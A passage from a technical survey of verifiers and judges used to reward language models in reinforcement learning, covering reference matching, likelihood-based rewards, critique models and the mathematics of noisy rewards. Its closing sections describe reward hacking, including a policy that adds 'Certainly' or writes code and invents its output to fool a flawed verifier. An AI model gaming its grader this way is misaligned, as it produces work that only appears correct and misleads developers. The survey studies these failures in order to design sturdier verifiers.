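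Whether a numerical response matches the reference answer can depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a response of 1 + 3.14 and a reference answer of 1 + π. The response is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but it can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. No fixed tolerance is right for both questions, so a judge has to infer the required precision from the question.

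A judge's prompt also needs to explain how to use the reference. Shi and colleagues measured how often 11 judges agreed with human preferences on five datasets. Adding a reference to an existing prompt that gave little guidance on how to use it raised average agreement from 72.3% to 74.0%. With their own prompts, agreement rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with one (RefEval). Simply telling the judge to pick the response more similar to the reference gave 77.7%. This is surprisingly high for open-ended tasks, and suggests that people mostly preferred the responses that resembled the references, which GPT-4o had written.

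### Rules first, then a model

A developer can combine a rule-based verifier with a judge. Rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. In a hybrid verifier, the rules therefore run first and a model rechecks only what they reject. If the rules have recall R and false positive rate F, and the model has r and f on the responses it rechecks, the hybrid has

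recall = R + (1 − R) · r

false positive rate = F + (1 − F) · f

Suppose a set of rules has a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 2%, and a model rechecks the responses the rules reject, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Recall rises to 98.6%, but the false positive rate rises to 11.8%. Such a hybrid can never accept fewer wrong responses than the rules alone. The model's false positive rate therefore matters, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is unreported for TinyV, a hybrid with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

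The main attraction of these hybrids is that they add little training time. TinyV adds about 6% to the time of a training step, though a similar hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested added 25.7% to training time. The drawback is that the model never rechecks answers that the rules accept. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts any answer off by one when the reference is 10,000 or larger, and a hybrid built on it would accept those wrong answers too.

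AutoVerifier's rules are small pieces of code that can also abstain instead of returning "correct" or "incorrect". A language model decides only if every rule that applies abstains. Zhao and colleagues derive the rules from errors that the verifier makes repeatedly on 5,000 labelled examples, and they add a rule only if it causes no new errors when they rerun the verifier on those examples. The rules reduced calls to the model by 32% and raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. A developer can also read and correct them, unlike a trained judge's criteria.

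A judge can also run code. Zhao and colleagues describe CoSineVerifier, which does calculations and unit conversions for scientific questions. Its 4-billion-parameter "Tool" version beat its 32-billion-parameter "Label" version on all three benchmarks for which they list both. Code can show that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π differ by about 0.0016, but the judge still has to decide whether that difference makes the answer wrong.

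### Wrong and incomplete references

If the reference is wrong, a judge that compares accurately rewards a wrong response. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases. They also describe an experiment that replaced references with wrong answers the model had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the references helped, while correcting the training update for the known error rate did not.

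References can also be correct but incomplete. In the same study, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original reference was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Adding more references helps if a question has a few possible answers. If it has too many to list, a rubric or a pairwise comparison is more suitable. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding proofs and open-ended questions from their test.

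Many datasets have no human-written references, so developers ask a model to write them. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that this works best when the model writing the references is stronger than the judge. With one existing prompt, the 11 judges averaged 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with references they wrote themselves and 74.0% with references from GPT-4o, which was stronger than all of them. GPT-4o also judged better with human-written references. Judges gained far less from writing their own references in these experiments than in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, perhaps because a judge's own answer can help it spot a wrong result but is less help in predicting which of two acceptable responses people will prefer.

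### Using the probability of the reference as a reward

A developer can also use a reference without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning, and a program puts the reference where the policy's final answer would go. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to the reference at that point. Reasoning that leads towards the right answer should make this probability high. Calculating it takes a single pass over the text and no second model.

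Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from exact matching. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the policy's answer and y* the reference. If y* is the only text that counts as correct, the expected reward for z is

Σ p(y | x, z) · [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = p(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers, and every term except the one for y* is zero. Suppose the reference is 6 and, after some piece of reasoning, the policy would answer "6" 30% of the time. Exact matching gives that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest. Their method, VeriFree, gives it 0.3 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy.

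VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning, and weights this training by the same probability. If the reasoning gives a total of 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the weight is small, so the policy hardly learns to write an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

The derivation fails if a correct answer can take several forms. If the reference is "8/5" and the policy would write "1.6" 90% of the time and "8/5" 5% of the time, the reward is 0.05, although the policy is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset and found a slight improvement. But they used math-verify to confirm that the answers were correct, and developers have the least need for an alternative to such a checker where it already works.

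Long references cause a further problem because a reference's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.53 for six tokens and 0.005 for fifty. Zhou and colleagues used only references of fewer than seven tokens.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product of the token probabilities with their mean. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their mean is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but increases the mean only to 0.55, so one unexpected synonym no longer dominates the reward. Using the product instead lowered the policy's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

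They also subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every reward in a group has no effect, so any benefit must come from the clipping, which gives zero reward to any reasoning that makes the reference less likely. Without this step, the TheoremQA score was 2.7 points lower.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with others on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

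| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 |
| Trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters | 52.0 |
| Rules | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

The fairest comparison is between RLPR and rules, since both used the same training questions. RLPR led by 1.0 point here, by 0.7 with a Gemma model and by 3.8 with a Llama model. Zhou and colleagues got a better result for VeriFree against the same type of trained verifier. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.9% for the policy trained with the verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods were about equal. However, the verifier's reward also included penalties for format and answer length, which VeriFree's did not.

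Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found much smaller differences between the two methods. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two mathematics datasets with short answers. In all four cases, VeriFree's reward and a mean-probability reward like RLPR's scored within one point of each other. VeriFree's reward beat exact matching by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The choice between a product and a mean of token probabilities probably matters less when answers have so few tokens.

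Both rewards ignore the answer that the policy actually wrote. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) takes it into account by asking whether reasoning that leads to this answer also tends to lead to the reference. For an answer a, a reference a* and sampled pieces of reasoning s_j, the reward is

r(a) = Σ p(a | s_j) · p(a* | s_j) / Σ p(a | s_j)

This is the average probability of the reference, weighted toward the reasoning most likely to produce the answer a. In the earlier question about quantum physics, the reference is "No", and the policy might reason in one of two ways. After the first, it would write "No" with a probability of 0.5 and "It is not deterministic" with 0.4. After the second, it would write "Yes" with 0.8 and "No" with 0.1. The answer "It is not deterministic" comes only from the first, so it gets a reward of 0.5, while "Yes" comes only from the second and gets 0.1. Exact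 matching would give both zero because neither is identical to the reference.

CER can also give credit to wrong answers. For the question about multiples of 7, the correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, and 13 scored 0.313. The paper describes this as partial credit for being close, but a count that is off by one is still wrong. When used for training on general questions, CER did better on average than exact matching, VeriFree and a trained verifier, and combining CER with rules did better still. On mathematics, CER was only about as good as rules.

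For long answers, the natural logarithm of the reference answer's probability performs best as a reward. If better reasoning raises the probability of a long reference from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, VeriFree's reward is still practically zero, but the logarithm rises by 4.6. *GeneralThinker* (2026) proposes the same reward because yes-or-no rewards give the policy little information.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on written proofs and on general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the reference text better. For a Llama model trained on proofs, they found:

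| Training method | Perplexity of the reference | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability, similar to RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 3.04 | none |

The policy trained on log-probability stopped reasoning almost entirely and did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference. Penalising short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues used a related reward and eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, but used about ten times as much training. Perplexity is also a narrow measure for such tasks, because a policy can write a good proof that looks nothing like the reference.

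## Verifiers that write a critique, and how the critique is checked

When a good proof looks nothing like the reference, a grader can look for mistakes in the proof instead of comparing the two. If the grader writes a critique rather than only a verdict, someone else can check the faults it describes.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. If a grader only marks the answer wrong, the reader has to redo the whole sum to check, but if the critique identifies the sixth digit from the right as the error and corrects it to 4, the reader can check one column.

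### From helping people to computing rewards

Saunders and colleagues wanted to help people supervise models on tasks that are hard to evaluate. They trained models on critiques written by people, mainly of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to those by human contractors in 63% of cases.

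The models also invented more bugs than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and reported more false ones, so developers have to trade recall (the share of real bugs caught) against precision (the share of reported bugs that are real). McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by sampling many critiques and giving each one a bonus for every passage it commented on. They don't know which balance would be best for training, and they didn't test whether the critiques led to better policies.

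They also ran the critic on answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

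In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe a model that writes a critique and then predicts a scalar reward from it, without a human reading the critique. They report that this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one, though Huang, He and colleagues found no such gain from two similar designs.

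### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Judges such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 learn largely from whether their verdict is right. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reinforce a mistaken or made-up critique that happens to reach the right verdict.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B, but o3 made three of the experts' four points and o3-mini made none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for the heading "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length of either response. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write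 the heading and ignore the limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Nothing in the example suggests pretence, so "spurious correctness", the term in *R-Align* (2026), fits better. *R-Align* describes a judge with 14 billion parameters that learned only from verdicts. On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences, the judge reached the right verdict with sound reasons in 40.1% of cases. Training that also penalised unsound reasons raised this to 54.0%.

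### Checking the faults reported in a proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade proofs without a reference. It describes any faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. To get training data, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

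R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score because of a fault that doesn't exist. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those scores. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the verifier's score. Its own score, R_meta, is also 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward becomes

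R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Suppose the problem is to show that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, and the proof reads: "n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). Both factors are even, so their product is divisible by 8." The theorem is true, but the last step doesn't follow, because 2 and 6 are both even and their product, 12, is not divisible by 8. Two even factors guarantee only divisibility by 4. The proof also needs the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4.

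If the mathematicians give this proof 0.5 for the missing step, the rules in the meta-verifier's prompt lead to these rewards:

| The verifier's analysis | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the missing step and also claims that the factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claims only that the factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
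| Finds the missing step but calls it fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the meta-verifier, the invented fault in the third row would earn the full reward. But the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious faults, so only R_score penalises a missed fault. In this example, a verifier that overlooks the gap earns more reward than one that finds it but judges it too harshly.

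On held-out proofs, adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may not reflect better critiques.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a policy that writes a proof followed by an analysis of its own proof. The policy's reward is

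R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_score now measures how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's. The total reward is slightly higher if the policy reports a fault than if it hides it, and much higher if it fixes the fault. Suppose the verifier gives the proof above 0.5. If the policy rates the proof as perfect, the reward is 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. If it identifies the missing step and scores itself 0.5, the reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it repairs the proof and correctly rates it as complete, the reward is 1.

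For the hardest contest problems, the trained model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the results, so the model can't have earned these scores just by exploiting its verifier. But the scores measure the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the meta-verifier contributed.

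### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

An invented fault is harder to expose in a critique of an advertisement than in a critique of a proof, because people can reasonably disagree about what matters in an advertisement. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore compare a judge's reasons with those that people gave for their preferences in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into separate, specific reasons. The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict, and another model pairs them with the human ones. Each reason can be paired only once, so a single vague remark can't match several. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the share of human reasons that the judge also gives, with partial credit for partial matches.

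Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 40% rationale consistency on 1,000 cases with an average of 4.4 human reasons each. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

To train a judge, they multiply a reward for its reasons by a reward for its verdict:

R = R_rationale · R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_rationale is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons:

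R_rationale = (1/H) · Σ P(k)

H is the number of human reasons. The sum runs over each position k in the judge's list that holds a matching reason, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and last match, then P(1) = 1, P(3) = 2/3 and the reward is 0.42. If the two matching reasons came first, the reward would be 0.50, so the judge learns to put the important reasons at the top. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. Both factors are necessary, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

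They trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning tasks:

| Judge and benchmark | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

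Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. It lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37.2%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, and fell to almost zero under training on both.

The researchers also used the larger judges to train a policy. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the one trained on verdicts alone. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and their confidence intervals overlap.

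Li and colleagues retested the method and found no advantage. Over seven benchmarks, a Qwen3-4B judge trained on reasons averaged 65.9%, the same as one trained only on verdicts. With Gemma3-12B, the averages were 66.6% with reasons and 67.4% with verdicts only. But the method needs human explanations, which limited it to 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples, while verdict-only training used them all. Doing about as well with a fifth of the data arguably counts in the method's favour.

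EnGRICH, Li and colleagues' own method, stretches that supply. A model learns from the 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of any two responses should cover. A second model then counts how many of them the judge's critique covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). The critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two of four points, leaves out one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out both of the other points, q would be 0.67, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. The judge's reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, where λ sets the weight of the critique, and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike in Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, a right verdict always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however poor its critique.

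EnGRICH raised the two averages to 69.2% and 70.3%. The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which also learns from human critiques but reduces each comparison to a single number, reached 66.3% and 67.2% in the same tests. Li and colleagues then trained policies with the Gemma judges and tested the policies on IFEval, where programs check whether a response obeys exact instructions. The policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge. This is good evidence that better critiques can help a policy, because no language model graded the test.

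### Sending one suspected fault to an outside checker

If a tool can check individual claims, a critique only has to identify which claim to check. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims, and looking up every one is slow. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick a claim that is probably false, which an external validator then checks against Wikipedia. The policy gets a reward of 1 and the critic 0 if the claim is true, and the rewards are reversed if it is false.

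The mathematical argument is short. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. A response is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, which is the same as saying that its lowest result on any criterion is 1. An ideal critic would always find a criterion with the lowest result, so nobody would have to check the rest. Training therefore aims for

max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(x, y, c)

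Wu and colleagues update both models with DPO. They train the policy toward responses that passed the check and away from those that failed, and they train the critic toward criticisms that the validator confirmed.

The validator first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic points to. Otherwise the critic could earn rewards by attributing false claims to the policy. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, explaining that the prayer took place in a church hall.

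The researchers used biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for testing. For Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, they found:

| Training method | Share of claims that are correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | none |
| Scalar reward model | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's lead of 2.2 points over checking every claim is small for a test on 50 people. But with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% over three runs and checking every claim averaged 79.3%, with standard deviations below two points. The reduction in the number of checks is much larger and less doubtful.

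For code, the critic proposes an input that might make the policy's program fail. The validator runs that program and a reference solution on the input and compares their outputs. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 with 2,000 training problems. Training with a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 with about 22,000 problems.

Two further experiments with biographies, using Qwen3-4B, suggest why the method works. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, 60.7% of claims were correct, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When they kept the validator but stopped training the critic, 82.5% were correct, compared with 81.7% under full RLAC. However, the policy had learned to avoid the fixed critic partly by saying less, and its biographies contained only 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6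 under full RLAC and 19.6 before training.

### Faults that no critique mentions

Checking a critic's accusation against Wikipedia can show that the accusation is false, but it won't reveal errors the critic missed. RLAC prompts its biography critic to rely on its existing knowledge. If the critic lacks the knowledge to spot a wrong date, it will pick another claim, and the policy may earn the full reward. Judges trained on human reasons have a similar limitation, because they are given those reasons only during training and have to find the faults themselves when they grade a policy's rollouts.

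The same problem affects the labels for new proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks any reported faults. If no valid fault turns up, the proof is labelled correct. If each analysis had a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight analyses would all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 would all miss it less than once in a million. But this assumes the analyses are independent. If the verifier can't work out why a step is wrong, it may miss the flaw every time. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests such flaws were uncommon in the proofs the experts checked.

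A judge may also recognise that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques. A grader that lowers a score only for a fault it can name may therefore accept some answers that it would have rejected if asked only for a verdict.

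## What mathematics says about learning from an imperfect judge

A judge that misses some faults can still train a good policy, as long as correct answers earn more than wrong ones on average. Mathematics can show how large this gap is and when it disappears. The results are reassuring for random errors, but much less so for errors that follow a pattern.

### Random errors

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and a judge with recall a and false positive rate b gives a reward of 1 to every response it accepts and 0 to the rest. A correct response earns a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the expected reward is

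p · a + (1 − p) · b = b + (a − b)p

With a perfect judge, the slope a − b is 1. The judge's errors reduce it, but a more accurate policy still gets a higher average reward as long as a is greater than b. If they are equal, the reward carries no information about accuracy, and if b is greater, training makes the policy less accurate.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same formula and state its assumptions. The judge's error rates must be the same for every question and response, and its errors may depend only on whether the response is correct. A judge that is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is written in a confident tone violates these assumptions.

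A strict judge (a = 0.86, b = 0.01) and a lenient one (a = 0.95, b = 0.10) both have a slope of 0.85. The lenient judge's average reward is 0.09 higher at every level of accuracy, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't favour any response over another. If training used raw rewards, both judges should therefore train a model equally well on average.

### What changes under GRPO

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant, and then divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the judge's errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

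(a − b) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = b + (a − b)p

Here q is the share of responses the judge accepts. For a perfect judge, the difference is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the share of the signal that survives the judge's errors:

| Policy's accuracy | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 66% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% |
| 90% | 61% | 75% |

A lenient judge's false positives add a lot of variance when the policy is usually wrong, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the signal. A strict judge's rejections of correct answers have the same effect when the policy is usually right. A developer who trains on hard questions should therefore prefer the strict judge. In one of Rad and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report it, the policy scored 16.0 when most judging errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong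 acceptances, although the slope was 0.3 in both cases. The policy scored only 20.8 even without judging errors, so the questions were hard for it, and the formula may explain the gap between the first two scores.

*OS-Themis* (2026) makes a related argument for strict judges. Once recall is high enough, losing a little of it is worthwhile if false positives fall by more. When the policy is right 10% of the time, 91% of the responses the strict judge accepts are correct, compared with 51% for the lenient judge.

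This benefit depends on the judge making a separate error for each rollout. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also analyses errors that affect a whole group at once. Suppose the judge has probability 1 − a of rejecting all the correct rollouts in a group together, and probability b of accepting all the wrong ones together. With the strict judge, the advantages are intact in 85.1% of groups, zero in 14.7% and reversed in 0.1%. With the lenient judge, the figures are 85.5%, 14.0% and 0.5%. The average signal is 85% of the original for both judges, whatever the policy's accuracy.

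Errors shared by a whole group also seem to do less harm in practice than errors in single rollouts. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and flipped 10% of the rewards. Its best score was 0.891 when they flipped the rewards of whole groups and 0.864 when they flipped those of single rollouts, compared with 0.900 without errors. The figure for single rollouts comes from only two runs.

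### Whether noise changes where training ends

Rad and colleagues also model how accuracy on a single question changes over time. In the simplest version, with η as the learning rate,

dp/dt = η · (a − b)/√(q(1 − q)) · p²(1 − p)²

If a is greater than b, accuracy rises towards 100% however noisy the judge is, so they conclude that noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. However, accuracy doesn't improve on a question that the policy never answers correctly, because p = 0 makes the right-hand side zero. The type of judging error also matters late in training. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but if it rejects even a small fixed share, the error rate falls only as 1/t. Halving the error rate then requires doubling the total training instead of increasing it by about 40%.

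El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach a less optimistic conclusion because they include the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀ is the starting model's accuracy and β the weight of the penalty, accuracy after each round is

p_new = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−(a − b) / (β√(q(1 − q)))))

where q uses the accuracy from the round before. They prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower with a noisy judge than with a perfect one, however long training lasts.

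The theorem doesn't quantify how much an imperfect judge lowers final accuracy. If the policy starts at 20% accuracy and β is 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of 68% with a perfect judge, 58% with the strict one and 59% with the lenient one. If β is 0.1, all three exceed 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore makes the drop in accuracy negligible, so the two papers' results conflict less than they seem to.

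El Mansouri and colleagues measured much larger losses. The accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school word problems fell from 74.3% to 69.4% with b = 0.1 and a = 0.8, and to 48.4% with b = 0.4 and a = 0.5. But training stopped after a fixed budget, so part of the loss may be due to slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the main experiments left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy, and that restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

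### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the obvious correction is to reverse the formula for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (reward − b) / (a − b)

For the lenient judge, this correction turns a reward of 1 into 1.06 and a reward of 0 into −0.12, so that a correct response earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. Under GRPO, however, the correction has no effect, because it only shifts and scales the rewards, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

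El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. In tests with two real reward models, this full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with the first and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the second. They also tried correcting the rewards alone, which by their own argument should be equivalent to no correction, but accuracy with the first reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. That 3.7-point drop is probably due to chance, so the smaller gains from the full correction may be too.

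The correction also needs good estimates of the error rates. To get them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A judge may catch these errors more or less often than the policy's own mistakes, so the estimates may be off for the policy's answers.

Cai and colleagues propose a second correction that requires only the recall, a. It replaces the advantages with weights of 1 − a for an accepted response and −a for a rejected one. For the lenient judge, these weights are +0.05 and −0.95. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.85, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate the recall during training, they use a small language model to check a sample of the responses that a rule-based verifier rejects.

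This version beat uncorrected rules on each of four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. But both weights are the reward minus the constant a, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the constant matters because real training uses small batches and clipping. The gain could also come from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

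In a harder test, they made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Recall exceeded the false positive rate in every format, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The simple theory doesn't predict this drop because it doesn't allow errors to depend on format. The two corrections raised the average score to 31.2% and 31.9%.

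### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose the lenient judge accepts some empty pattern, such as a confident opening with no answer after it, 60% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.10 + 0.85p on average, so training favours the pattern on any question that the policy answers correctly less than 59% of the time. Being stricter on other answers doesn't help, because honest attempts then earn less. If the strict judge accepted the pattern equally often, the threshold would rise to 69%.

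A test before training could easily miss the problem. If the pattern appears in 1% of wrong responses, it adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the false positive rate. Once the policy uses it in every response, the judge accepts 60% of responses and the reward no longer depends on correctness. GRPO doesn't protect against this. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage if the other rewards in the group stay the same.

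In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an accurate verifier for sums of decimal numbers. In one run the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", and in another any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the accurate verifier. In the first run the policy put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct reasoning, while in the second it wrote code, invented the output and stopped doing the arithmetic.

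To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would get from an accurate verifier. A common pattern with a negative value leads to collapse, because rewarding it reinforces bad answers. If the value is positive, accuracy stops rising too early. Rare patterns with a negative value tend to die out.

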